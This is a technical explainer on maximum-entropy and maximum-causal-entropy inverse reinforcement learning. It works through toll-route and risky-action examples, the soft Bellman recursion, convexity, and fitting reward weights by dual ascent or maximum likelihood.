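The Bayesian method in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* would distinguish the two cases. With a flat prior, which treats all weights as equally plausible, and an exponential model of the three-way choice, the resulting distribution for the toll weight centres near −0.64. Its standard deviation is roughly 0.6 after five trips and 0.06 after 500, so five trips leave open whether the driver minds tolls at all. Their paper does use maximum entropy, but to justify a prior that treats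 each state's reward as independent of the others.

The two learners also behave differently. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal one for the average reward under the updated distribution. In this example, that policy takes the free route every day. The maximum-entropy learner pays tolls on 45% of trips, because it has to match how often the driver pays them.

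### Whole routes or single turns

Ramachandran and Amir also model the driver's choices one junction at a time. The probability of a turn is proportional to the exponential of the reward the driver would collect by making that turn and then following the best route. With a single junction this is the same as the maximum-entropy model, but with several junctions the two models can be very different.

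Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. In the turn-by-turn model, the driver takes the shared road half the time, so the two routes that use it have a probability of 25% each and the third has 50%. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The turn-by-turn probabilities change for the return trip from B to A, although the routes are the same.

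Machine-learning researchers call this label bias. A route competes only with the alternatives at each junction along it, not with routes that branched off earlier, so the worst route can come out as the most likely. If the route that shares no road with the others has a reward 0.5 lower than theirs, the turn-by-turn model still gives it 38% and the better routes 31% each. The maximum-entropy model gives it 23% and the others 38% each.

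### Counting the options

Equal thirds is a sensible prediction only if the three routes are distinct options. If two of them share every road until the last fifty metres, where they pass on either side of a traffic island, few people would expect the island to draw drivers away from the third route. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) makes this objection with a network of the same shape. It argues that as the separate stretches of the two similar routes shrink to nothing, the probabilities should approach 25% for each of them and 50% for the third, the split that Ziebart and colleagues had presented as a defect. The turn-by-turn model doesn't solve the problem, because it also ignores how much the routes overlap and gives that split however short the shared road is.

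The problem affects the inferred reward as well as the predictions. Suppose the map lists the free route twice, because a median strip divides one stretch of it into two road segments. The driver's habits are the same and the average is still 0.6 tolls, but the model now has four options:

| | Free route listed once | Free route listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Toll weight | −0.64 | −0.23 |
| Free route, all copies | 55% | 58% |
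| One toll | 29% | 23% |
| Two tolls | 15% | 18% |
| Average tolls | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Half of the listed options are now free, so a much weaker dislike of tolls produces the same average. The performance guarantee still holds, because both versions match the driver's average. But the weight gives wrong predictions when someone uses it elsewhere. On a correct map of the same three routes, a weight of −0.23 predicts 0.85 tolls per trip.

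To save computing time, Ziebart and colleagues compared each recorded trip in Pittsburgh with a limited class of reasonably good paths, so the weights depend partly on which paths they included. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that using a generated list of routes can lead to inconsistent estimates unless the analyst corrects for how the list was generated.

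In Snoswell and colleagues' version of the derivation, the arbitrary step is the choice of a reference distribution. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from this reference, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, their reference gives every route equal weight, and the solution is the same exponential. Listing a route twice changes the reference, but counting each copy as half returns the toll weight to −0.64. A distribution is therefore "least committed" only relative to some list of options, which the principle of maximum entropy does not supply.

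### Proposals for similar routes

Transport economists met this problem decades ago. In their logit models, which have the same exponential form, the ratio of two routes' probabilities depends only on those two routes, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) describes the usual fix, which corrects each route's utility for its overlap with other routes. The paper itself proposes a penalty that depends on the options available at each junction along the route. Tran and colleagues describe another approach, which assigns traffic to road segments instead of probabilities to routes. This automatically links routes that share a road, without anyone having to list the routes.

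Mai and colleagues change the entropy by giving each junction its own weight μ. In their three-route example, the probability of the separate route becomes 1/(1 + 2^μ), where μ is the weight of the junction where the other two routes split. With μ = 1 the probability is one third, as in the standard method, and it rises towards a half as μ approaches 0. The learner estimates these weights from the data along with the reward, using features such as how many routes pass through a road. Mai and colleagues report that their method recovers rewards and routes better than the standard method, both on taxi data and in a grid world. The drawback is that it has to infer a second set of unknowns from the same trips.

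Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, wrote about robots, whose possible movements form a continuum in which almost every trajectory has near-copies. In their model, LESS, the exponential weight of a trajectory is divided by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

The similarity s is largest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases as their features become more different. Two identical copies of the free route each count for half, which restores the weight of −0.64.

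Bobu and colleagues tested the model's predictions on 77 people recruited online, who chose among routes drawn on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When one good route passed on the left and one on the right, 47.5% chose the left. A second group saw two more good routes on the right. The exponential model predicts that the left route's share would fall to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the exponential model's prediction but not from that of LESS. However, the second group had only 37 people, and the true share could plausibly lie between about 25% and 57%. Neither model predicts the preference people showed for one of the three routes on the right over the other two.

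The evidence that LESS infers rewards better is weaker. In simulations, each model inferred the reward more accurately when the demonstrations came from that model, so which one infers better depends on which one describes people. In an experiment with a real robot arm, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a mug. The true reward was unknown, so Bobu and colleagues measured how much the inferred reward varied when they compared the demonstration with different random samples of alternative movements. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, the reward inferred by LESS varied less than the exponential model's with one demonstration and up to 100 sampled alternatives, but this advantage disappeared with 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the reward inferred by LESS varied more.

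LESS also leaves the designer to decide what counts as similar. If tolls are the only feature, two free roads on opposite sides of the city have identical features, and LESS treats them as one option. A driver might well use free roads more often when there are two, in which case the exponential model, which counts the roads separately, would be closer to the truth.

The same problem arises when language models are trained on human preferences. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats. Adding "feline" as a third option lowers the probability a logit model gives to "dog" from a half to a third. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward to such preferences is not robust to near-copies among the options, and that giving less weight to similar options makes it robust. In an experiment with language models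 as the judges, adding near-copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

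## Environments with chance and causal entropy

The exponential formula assigns higher probability to trajectories with higher reward. This is reasonable when the driver alone decides the route. If ice or a closed bridge also affects where the car ends up, the trajectory depends partly on luck, and the formula overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with a payoff of 1 and a risky action with a payoff of 3 or −5, each equally likely. Payoff is the only feature, and its weight is 1. The risky action has an average payoff of −1, so an agent with this reward should usually choose the safe action.

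In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues dealt with chance by multiplying each trajectory's exponential weight by the probability of its random outcomes:

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ · f(τ)) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

As before, an action is as likely as all the trajectories that begin with it together. For the two actions above, the formula gives:

| Trajectory | Payoff | Chance of the outcome | Weight | Probability |
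|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | e ≈ 2.72 | 21.3% |
| Risky, wins | 3 | 1/2 | e³/2 ≈ 10.04 | 78.7% |
| Risky, loses | −5 | 1/2 | e⁻⁵/2 ≈ 0.003 | 0.03% |

In the table, the agent takes the risky action about 79% of the time and wins almost every time it does. No policy can achieve this, because half of all risky choices lose. The average payoff in the table is 2.57, but an agent that actually took the risky action 79% of the time would average −0.57. Changing the loss from −5 to −500 still gives about 79%, because the losing trajectory already had almost no weight.

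Gleave and Toyer make the same point with an example called RiskyPath. An agent can take a two-step route that is certain to reach a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If each reward counts once, on arrival, the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. The 2008 formula still gives the shortcut a probability of one third without discounting, and more than one half if the discount factor is below about 0.31, because discounting reduces the reward at the end of the longer route.

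This also breaks the performance guarantee. Suppose an expert takes the risky action 12% of the time and so has an average payoff of 0.76. The trajectory probabilities in the 2008 formula give the same average when the payoff weight is about 0.10. But with that weight, the formula assigns the risky action a probability of 47%, and an agent who acts on it averages only 0.06. No payoff weight brings that probability below about 47%, so no weight gives the agent a noticeably higher average or represents this expert's behavior.

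### What the 2008 paper assumed

Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation. Their exact version treats the outcome of every action as settled by chance before the agent moves. The environment is then deterministic, so the ordinary exponential formula applies, and the model averages the resulting path probabilities over all possible sets of outcomes.

In the example, the agent would take the risky action 88% of the time when it is going to win and 0.2% of the time when it is going to lose, which averages to 44%. This is how an agent that can see the future would behave, and it is still far from what an agent without foresight should do.

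The exact version usually takes too much computation, so Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant Z is the same for every random outcome. The second assumption is badly wrong in the example, where Z is 22.8 if the risky action will win and 2.7 if it will lose. Their taxi results do not depend on either assumption, because the road network in their model is deterministic.

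### Conditioning only on the past

An agent can respond only to what has already happened. To build this into the model, Ziebart and colleagues in 2010 borrowed an idea from the theory of communication channels with feedback. The causally conditioned probability of a sequence of actions is

P(a₀, a₁, … ‖ s₀, s₁, …) = P(a₀ | s₀) × P(a₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁) × P(a₂ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂) × …

Each factor in a causally conditioned probability depends only on the states and actions up to that point. In an ordinary conditional probability, written with a single bar, each factor may depend on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. An observer who learns that the agent received −5 knows that it took the risky action, but the agent did not know the outcome when it chose.

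In a Markov decision process whose features add up over steps, the best choice depends only on the current state and the time, so each factor reduces to π(a | s). The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the policy's factors and the environment's. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the general task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Here the unknown process is the person's policy and the known one is the environment.

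Causal entropy is the expected value of minus the logarithm of the causally conditioned probability:

H(A ‖ S) = E[−log π(a₀ | s₀) − log π(a₁ | s₁) − …]

With discounting, the later terms shrink by γ, γ² and so on, as rewards do. For a fixed starting state, the entropy of the whole trajectory splits into two parts:

trajectory entropy = E[−Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] + E[−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The first part is the entropy of the transitions and the second is the causal entropy. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin to choose between the safe and the risky action. This choice contributes 1 bit of causal entropy. If the agent takes the risky action, a second fair coin flip decides whether it wins or loses, which adds another bit. This happens half the time, so the transitions contribute 0.5 bits on average, and the trajectory has 1.5 bits of entropy in total.

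With no features to match, the agent maximises trajectory entropy by taking the risky action two thirds of the time. Safe, win and lose are then equally likely, which gives 1.58 bits of entropy. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain outcomes. This problem is separate from the impossible luck in the 2008 formula, because here winning and losing keep their true chances. Causal entropy is instead highest when the agent takes each action half the time. In a deterministic environment, transitions add no entropy, so the two entropies are equal.

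### The soft Bellman recursion

The 2010 method chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's average features f̄. As before, the Lagrangian adds the matching requirement to the objective, with one multiplier per feature:

L = H(A ‖ S) + θ · (μ(π) − f̄)

For fixed θ, the term θ · f̄ is a constant. What remains for the policy to maximise is

E[Σ γᵗ (θ · f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ))],

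which is the expected reward plus a bonus for causal entropy. The policy that maximises this sum is the soft-optimal policy for θ.

To find it, start at the last step. In state s the agent must choose action probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) (θ · f(s, a) − log p(a)).

This is the same problem that gave the exponential formula for routes, with actions in place of routes, so p(a) is proportional to exp(θ · f(s, a)). Substituting these probabilities into the sum gives its maximum, log Σ exp(θ · f(s, a)).

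One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward and also leads to a new state. The agent cannot choose which state chance delivers, so the action's value includes the average over the possible states. Apart from this extra term, the problem is the same as at the last step, and the argument repeats back to the start:

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

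π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. V is zero after the last step, and with a fixed number of steps, Q, V and π all depend on how many steps remain. This is Theorem 1 in the 2010 paper. Ziebart and colleagues prove it without discounting by differentiating the Lagrangian.

Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with the maximum gives the standard Bellman recursion for an optimal policy, so researchers call this version the soft Bellman recursion. With n actions, the log-sum-exp lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus log n.

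In the example, Q is 1 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one. The agent takes the risky action with probability e⁻¹/(e¹ + e⁻¹), or about 12%. The value V is 1.13, of which 0.76 is expected payoff and 0.37 is entropy, measured with natural logarithms. The expert whom the 2008 formula could not represent is therefore soft-optimal with a payoff weight of 1. In RiskyPath, the soft-optimal policy almost never takes the shortcut.

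The recursion also handles later choices. Suppose losing no longer ends the game but lets the agent choose between rewards of −5 and −1. The state after a loss then has a value of log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻¹) ≈ −0.98. The risky action is now worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−0.98) ≈ 1.01, almost the same as the safe one, so the agent takes it about half the time.

So far the entropy bonus has had a weight of 1. If its weight is a temperature β, the second line becomes V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). In the original one-step problem, the agent takes the risky action 1.8% of the time with β = 0.5 and 40% of the time with β = 5. Reward weights θ with a bonus weight of β produce the same policy as θ/β with a bonus weight of 1, so we can infer only the ratio θ/β from behaviour in one environment.

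### The deterministic case again

If every action has a certain result and γ = 1, the recursion leads back to the exponential formula for routes. The log-probability of each action is then

log π(a | s) = θ · f(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Adding these up along a trajectory cancels all the values except the first, which leaves log P(τ) = θ · f(τ) − V(s₀). This is the earlier formula, with Z(θ) = exp V(s₀). Mai and colleagues also note that the 2008 and 2010 models coincide when the environment is deterministic.

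This explains how a driver who decides one turn at a time can still choose each of three equally good routes with probability one third. A road that leads to two of these routes has a value log 2 higher than a road that leads to one, so the driver takes it twice as often. Ramachandran and Amir's turn-by-turn model does not add value to a road for leading to more routes.

### The derivation from relative entropy

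In the notation of the recursion, the 2008 formula computes the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′).

The exponential sum now includes the chance outcomes, and the best outcome dominates it. The risky action therefore has a value of 2.31 instead of −1, which is almost exactly the winning payoff of 3 minus log 2 ≈ 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues call the implication "disconcerting": it is as if the agent could choose the next state by giving up −log P(s′ | s, a) in reward, which is 0.69 for a win on the coin flip.

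Snoswell and colleagues object that the 2008 argument for random environments was heuristic, and they derive the same formula without the two assumptions. Their reference distribution q gave every route equal weight in a deterministic environment. In a random one, q(τ) is the product of the starting and transition probabilities along τ, with no factors for the agent's choices. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q gives exactly P(τ) ∝ q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)).

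Both models minimise the divergence of P from q. If a real policy produces P, then P and q contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio P(τ)/q(τ). Only the policy's factors are left, so the divergence equals minus the causal entropy. Minimising it over distributions that some policy can produce gives the 2010 model. Snoswell and colleagues minimise it over all distributions that match the averages, including those in which favourable transitions are more probable than the environment allows. Their exact derivation gives the same model as the heuristic argument it replaces, and that model still takes the risky action 79% of the time.

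This approach also connects the 2008 model to relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Boularias and colleagues proposed in 2011. That method includes a baseline policy's choices in the reference distribution, so it favours behaviour close to the baseline. It reduces to the 2008 model if all trajectories have the same length and the baseline picks actions uniformly at random.

### When suitable weights exist

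The recursion finds the soft-optimal policy for any given weights, but it doesn't guarantee that weights exist that make this policy match the expert. Ziebart and colleagues rely on strong duality, for which they give two conditions. Strong duality means that the best value of the original problem equals that of the problem of choosing the multipliers.

One condition is that some policy can produce the required averages. This holds if the expert acted in the same environment and the averages are exact. It can fail when the averages are estimated from only a few recordings. Every policy in the safe and risky example averages between −1 and 1, so if the only recording shows an agent winning 3, no policy can match it.

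They also require full support, meaning the solution gives every available action a positive probability. An expert who always plays safe violates this condition, and the payoff weight would have to be infinite, like the toll weight of the driver who never pays a toll. Ziebart and colleagues assume full support for simplicity and note that requiring a match only to within some small ε removes the difficulty.

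The minimax argument for maximum entropy also holds in environments with chance. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the policy with maximum causal entropy has the lowest worst-case log loss for a forecaster who knows the environment's probabilities and predicts each action from what has happened so far.

### Is the problem convex?

Strong duality is easiest to establish for convex problems, in which any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted and every local optimum is global. Whether this problem is convex depends on the variables used to describe the policy, so Ziebart and colleagues are right to call their formulation convex, and Gleave and Toyer are right to call theirs "not convex in general".

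Gleave and Toyer use the action probabilities π(a | s). Suppose a driver pays a toll only by taking a motorway ramp and then choosing the toll lane. If the driver takes the ramp with probability p and then the toll lane with probability q, the average number of tolls is pq. Both p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, q = 1 give an average of 0.25, but the point halfway between them, p = 0.375, q = 0.75, gives about 0.28. The policies that match this average therefore do not form a convex set.

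Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probabilities of whole sequences of actions as variables. The product pq is then a single variable, so the matching requirement is linear.

Occupancy measures achieve the same thing with far fewer variables. The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

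Both the feature expectations and the flow of probability between states are linear in ρ:

μ(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) f(s, a)

Σ ρ(s, a) = P(s₀ = s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

In the second equation, the left-hand sum runs over the actions in s, and the right-hand sum over all the ways of arriving there. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for its state recovers the policy. The causal entropy becomes

H = −Σ ρ(s, a) log(ρ(s, a) / ρ(s)),

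where ρ(s) is the total for state s. This function is concave, so the problem of maximising it under linear constraints is convex. (If the policy depends on the time, there is one ρ for each step.) In the toll example, both matching policies put 0.25 on the toll lane, and so does the point halfway between their occupancy measures. The policy recovered from that point takes the ramp with probability 0.375 and then the toll lane with probability two thirds.

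Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*, prove the equivalence for mean-field games, a more complicated setting in which each agent in a very large population responds to how the whole population is distributed over the states. They show that the problem is non-convex in policies but convex in occupancy measures, that both versions have the same optimal value, and that the convex version has no duality gap. Occupancy measures explain why the standard method for convex problems works when Gleave and Toyer apply it to their non-convex version.

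Anahtarci and colleagues assume an expert who maximises reward with no entropy bonus. This expert never takes an action when a better one is available, so the full-support condition fails unless all the available actions are equally good. When it fails, finite weights can come close to the expert's averages but cannot match them exactly.

### Tasks without a last step

The recursion starts from the last step, but some tasks, such as keeping a machine running, have no last step. Anahtarci and colleagues point out that the older method fails over an infinite horizon because the distribution over whole paths is generally ill-defined. A policy that keeps randomising gives every individual infinite path probability zero, but its discounted causal entropy remains finite.

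Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, maximised discounted causal entropy while matching discounted feature expectations. Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018) continued this work in a journal paper of the same title, which Anahtarci and colleagues credit with the use of occupancy measures for the infinite-horizon problem. The solution has the same form as before, except that the number of steps left is always infinite, so Q, V and π no longer depend on time. V must satisfy

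V(s) = log Σ exp(θ · f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)).

If two guesses for V differ by at most d in any state, applying the right-hand side to both gives results that differ by at most γd. When γ is below 1, repeating the calculation shrinks any error towards zero, and there is exactly one solution.

The discount is essential because the entropy bonus accumulates. An agent with two equivalent actions and no reward gains log 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step, for a total of log 2/(1 − γ), which is 6.9 when γ = 0.9 and infinite when γ = 1. The same effect made Z(θ) infinite for the driver who could circle either of two blocks at a penalty of 0.5 per lap, because the penalty was smaller than the bonus for choosing between the blocks at random.

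A task that ends can fit the same framework if the agent moves to a final state and stays there forever. Gleave and Toyer warn that many programs wrongly give this state an implicit reward of zero. The sign of the reward before the end can then determine the behaviour. They cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who found that a constant positive reward until the episode ends is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour in Hopper, a simulated robot, so a learner can appear to have inferred a useful reward when it has only learned to keep the episode going.

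Some problems call for the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted total. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend the method to this case, following 2023 work by Wu and colleagues on single agents. They define causal entropy as the long-run average of −log π(a | s), and the occupancy measure as the long-run share of time the agent spends on each state and action. They also assume that, under any given policy, the system settles into the same long-run pattern from every starting state, because these averages could otherwise depend on where the agent starts.

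For linear rewards, the problem is again convex in occupancy measures. The soft Bellman recursion is the difficult part because it no longer has a discount factor to shrink errors, and it determines V only up to an added constant. Alkır and colleagues need the recursion for a second, more flexible class of rewards that are not weighted sums of a fixed list of features. They restore the shrinkage by subtracting a part common to all states and actions from the transition probabilities. The remaining probabilities sum to less than 1, and the shortfall acts as a discount factor.

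## Fitting the reward weights

The soft Bellman recursion gives a policy for any set of reward weights. To find the weights that reproduce the expert's average features, the learner starts from a guess, compares the resulting policy's averages with the expert's, and corrects the guess. With linear rewards, this search cannot get stuck in a local optimum, but the learner needs a model of the environment and has to plan again after every correction.

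### The algorithm

Start with θ = 0 and repeat three steps:

1. In the backward pass, work from the last time step to the first, computing Q, V and the soft-optimal policy π for the current weights.
2. In the forward pass, work from the first time step to the last, computing how often π visits each state: Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). Multiply the frequency of each state and action by its features and add up the results to get μ(π).
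3. Replace θ with θ + α(f̄ − μ(π)), where f̄ is the expert's average and α is a step size.

If the learner pays more tolls than the expert, the toll weight falls and the learner pays fewer under the next policy. Gleave and Toyer call this procedure dual ascent.

The driver who pays 0.6 tolls per trip on average has routes with 0, 1 and 2 tolls. Suppose the first junction offers a free road and a toll road, and the toll road leads to a second junction with a free exit and an exit with another toll. With a toll weight of −0.40, the backward pass starts at the second junction, whose value is log(1 + e^−0.40) ≈ 0.51. At the first junction, the toll road is then worth −0.40 + 0.51 = 0.11 and the free road 0. Under the resulting policy, the driver takes the toll road 53% of the time and, once on the toll road, pays the second toll 40% of the time.

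The forward pass turns these probabilities into frequencies. The learner pays the first toll on 53% of trips and the second on 0.53 × 0.40 ≈ 21%, so it averages 0.74 tolls per trip. This is 0.14 more than the driver's average, so with a step size of 1 the weight falls from −0.40 to −0.54.

| Round | Toll weight | Learner's average tolls | Expert minus learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
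| 2 | −0.40 | 0.74 | −0.14 |
| 3 | −0.54 | 0.66 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| Limit | −0.64 | 0.60 | 0 |

Near the end, each round removes about 55% of the remaining error. A step size of 4 would overshoot every time and never settle.

### The cost of one round

Each pass handles every possible transition once per time step. With |S| states, |A| actions and T time steps, a pass takes on the order of T|S|²|A| operations if any action can lead to any state. On a road network, each turn leads to a single road, so the number of operations grows only as T times the number of turns. Listing every route would be impractical, because 50 junctions with two exits each can produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, routes.

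Recorded trips also differ in length, and a separate backward pass for each length makes the computation grow with T². Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by adding a state where finished trips stay, at no reward, until the longest one ends. This made their program about 10 times faster on a 4-by-4 grid and 100 times faster on an 8-by-8 one.

They also found that the passes Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 are only approximate when outcomes are random. The backward pass uses the 2008 formula, which overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes, while the forward pass uses the true probabilities. On a small grid of slippery ice, exact passes for the same model reduced the error from 634 to 55, measured as the value a planner loses by using the learned reward, summed over all states.

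### Why the update is a difference of averages

In the Lagrangian for maximum causal entropy, the weights θ multiply the difference between the learner's averages and the expert's. Maximising it over policies leaves a function of θ alone:

L(θ) = V(s₀) − θ · f̄

V(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state under weights θ. The right multipliers minimise L, a problem that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call "min-max" because the learner minimises over rewards an objective it has already maximised over policies.

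The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the soft-optimal probabilities. Differentiating the recursion therefore gives

∂V(s)/∂θ = Σ π(a | s) ∂Q(s, a)/∂θ

∂Q(s, a)/∂θ = f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ∂V(s′)/∂θ

The expected feature totals from each state onwards under π satisfy the same two equations, so ∂V(s₀)/∂θ is μ(π). The gradient of L is therefore μ(π) − f̄, and the update is a gradient descent step on L.

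In the toll example, L(θ) = log(1 + e^θ + e^(2θ)) − 0.6θ. It falls from 1.10 at θ = 0 to its minimum of 0.97 at θ = −0.64. The minimum equals the entropy of the fitted distribution, 0.97 nats (1.41 bits), so the original problem and the multiplier problem have the same best value, as strong duality requires.

### Why the loss is convex

For any fixed policy π, the Lagrangian is H + θ · (μ(π) − f̄), where H is the policy's causal entropy. This is affine in θ (linear plus a constant). L(θ) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, and a maximum of affine functions is convex, so every local minimum of L is also a global one.

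The argument holds only if the reward is linear in the weights. The features can be any function of the state, such as the square of the speed. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this condition and then drop it, because their reward depends on the distance between the features and a learned point in curved space.

The more sharply L curves, the more precisely the data determine the weights. In a deterministic environment, the curvature is the variance of the feature totals under the learner's policy, which is 0.55 at the solution of the toll example. When outcomes are random, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that only variation due to the agent's own choices contributes to the curvature. With a payoff weight of 1 in the safe and risky example, the payoff has a variance of 2.33, but the curvature is 0.42 because the rest of the variance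 comes from random outcomes.

L can also be flat in some direction. On the four routes to the airport, adding a multiple of (2, 3, 1) to the weights leaves the predictions unchanged, so the updates never move the weights in that direction. From a start at zero, the weights end at (0.10, −0.20, 0.40), which describes a driver who likes motorway miles and tolls. From (−2, −2, −2), they end at (−1.62, −2.77, −0.46), which describes a driver who dislikes all three features. Both fits reproduce the same averages and differ only because they started from different weights.

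### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Another way to fit the weights is to choose those that make the recorded actions most probable, without reference to entropy. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the log-probability of a trajectory is θ · f(τ) − V(s₀), because the values of the later states cancel. The average over the recorded trajectories is then −L(θ), even if there is only one trajectory, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising L.

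With random outcomes, each action's log-probability contains the average value of the possible next states instead of the value of the state the agent reached. The values still cancel on average if the expectations are exact. Gleave and Toyer use this to prove that the two objectives have the same gradient up to sign. They warn that this step fails for a finite sample, where outcomes may not occur at their true frequencies, but consider it a reasonable approximation with many demonstrations. If γ is below 1, the result also requires multiplying each action's log-probability by γᵗ, so the sum is no longer an ordinary log-likelihood.

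### When luck separates the two

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the exact difference for finite data. With a temperature of 1 and a fixed starting state, any recorded trajectory satisfies

−log-likelihood = V(s₀) − θ · f(τ) + Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − Σ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′)].

The first two terms on the right are the trajectory's min-max loss. The bracket measures luck, which is the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states it could have reached. It averages to zero over infinitely many trajectories, but not over a small sample such as ten.

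Suppose an agent faces the choice between the safe payoff of 1 and the gamble on 3 or −5 ten times, and gambles twice. The recorded average depends on how the two gambles turn out:

| Two gambles | Average payoff | Weight from min-max loss | Weight from likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One win, one loss | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two wins | 1.4 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Two losses | −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.69 |

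The likelihood depends only on the choices, which are the same in every row. The min-max loss also depends on the recorded payoffs, so after two losses the agent appears to prefer lower payoffs. After two wins, no policy can match an average payoff of 1.4, so the weight grows without limit.

The likelihood gives the more sensible answer here, but in longer tasks the negative log-likelihood may not be convex, because the luck term is a difference between convex functions, which can curve either way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem in which the first action affects which of two states the agent reaches. Rewards come only at the second step, and their two weights are unknown. For one recorded trajectory, the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at weights (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them, at (−1, 3), and a convex function cannot be higher at the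 midpoint than at both ends.

A gradient search on the likelihood is therefore not guaranteed in general to find the best weights, whereas the min-max loss is convex whatever the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method for random environments is both statistically optimal and practical to compute. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that the likelihood is not convex in this case. They suggested fitting the model to the recorded averages, running the resulting policy in the environment to improve the estimates of those averages, and fitting again, which removes some of the chance variation.

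The luck term also disappears if every state has a value of zero. This happens if the reward for each action is its log-probability under some policy, which is then soft-optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, on any data, behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood is the same as minimising the min-max loss over rewards of this kind.

### Averages that no finite weights can match

If every recorded driver takes the free route, no finite toll weight matches their average toll, so every update lowers the weight further. With a step size of 1, the weight reaches −1 after one round, about −4.7 after 100 and about −6.9 after 1,000. The predictions are already good after 100 rounds, with 99% of trips on the free route, but the size of the weight reflects only when the search stopped.

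The standard remedy is to require only an approximate match. Suppose the learner's average for feature j may miss the expert's by an amount eⱼ, which can be anything between −εⱼ and εⱼ. The Lagrangian then contains θ · (μ(π) − f̄ − e), and the learner chooses e as well as the policy. The best choice makes each miss as large as permitted, with the opposite sign to θⱼ, which adds εⱼ|θⱼ| to the loss:

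L(θ) = V(s₀) − θ · f̄ + Σ εⱼ|θⱼ|

The tolerance on the averages becomes a penalty on the weights. *Efficient Multiclass Implementations of L1-Regularized Maximum Entropy* uses the same pairing of tolerance and penalty to train classifiers.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the drivers who never pay a toll get a finite weight of −2.38, at which the learner averages 0.1 tolls. The driver who averages 0.6 tolls gets −0.47 instead of −0.64. If the tolerance is 0.4 or more, this driver's weight is exactly zero, because choosing among the routes at random already gives an average within the tolerance.

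A softer version allows a miss of any size but subtracts a multiple of its square from the entropy. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this problem always has a solution, even when no distribution matches the averages. The penalty on the weights is then also squared. If the multiple is 5, the penalty is 0.05θ², and the toll weight for the drivers who never pay is about −1.8. The squared penalty also removes flat directions. On the airport routes, it selects the equivalent set of weights with the smallest sum of squares, although the data don't favor that set over the others.

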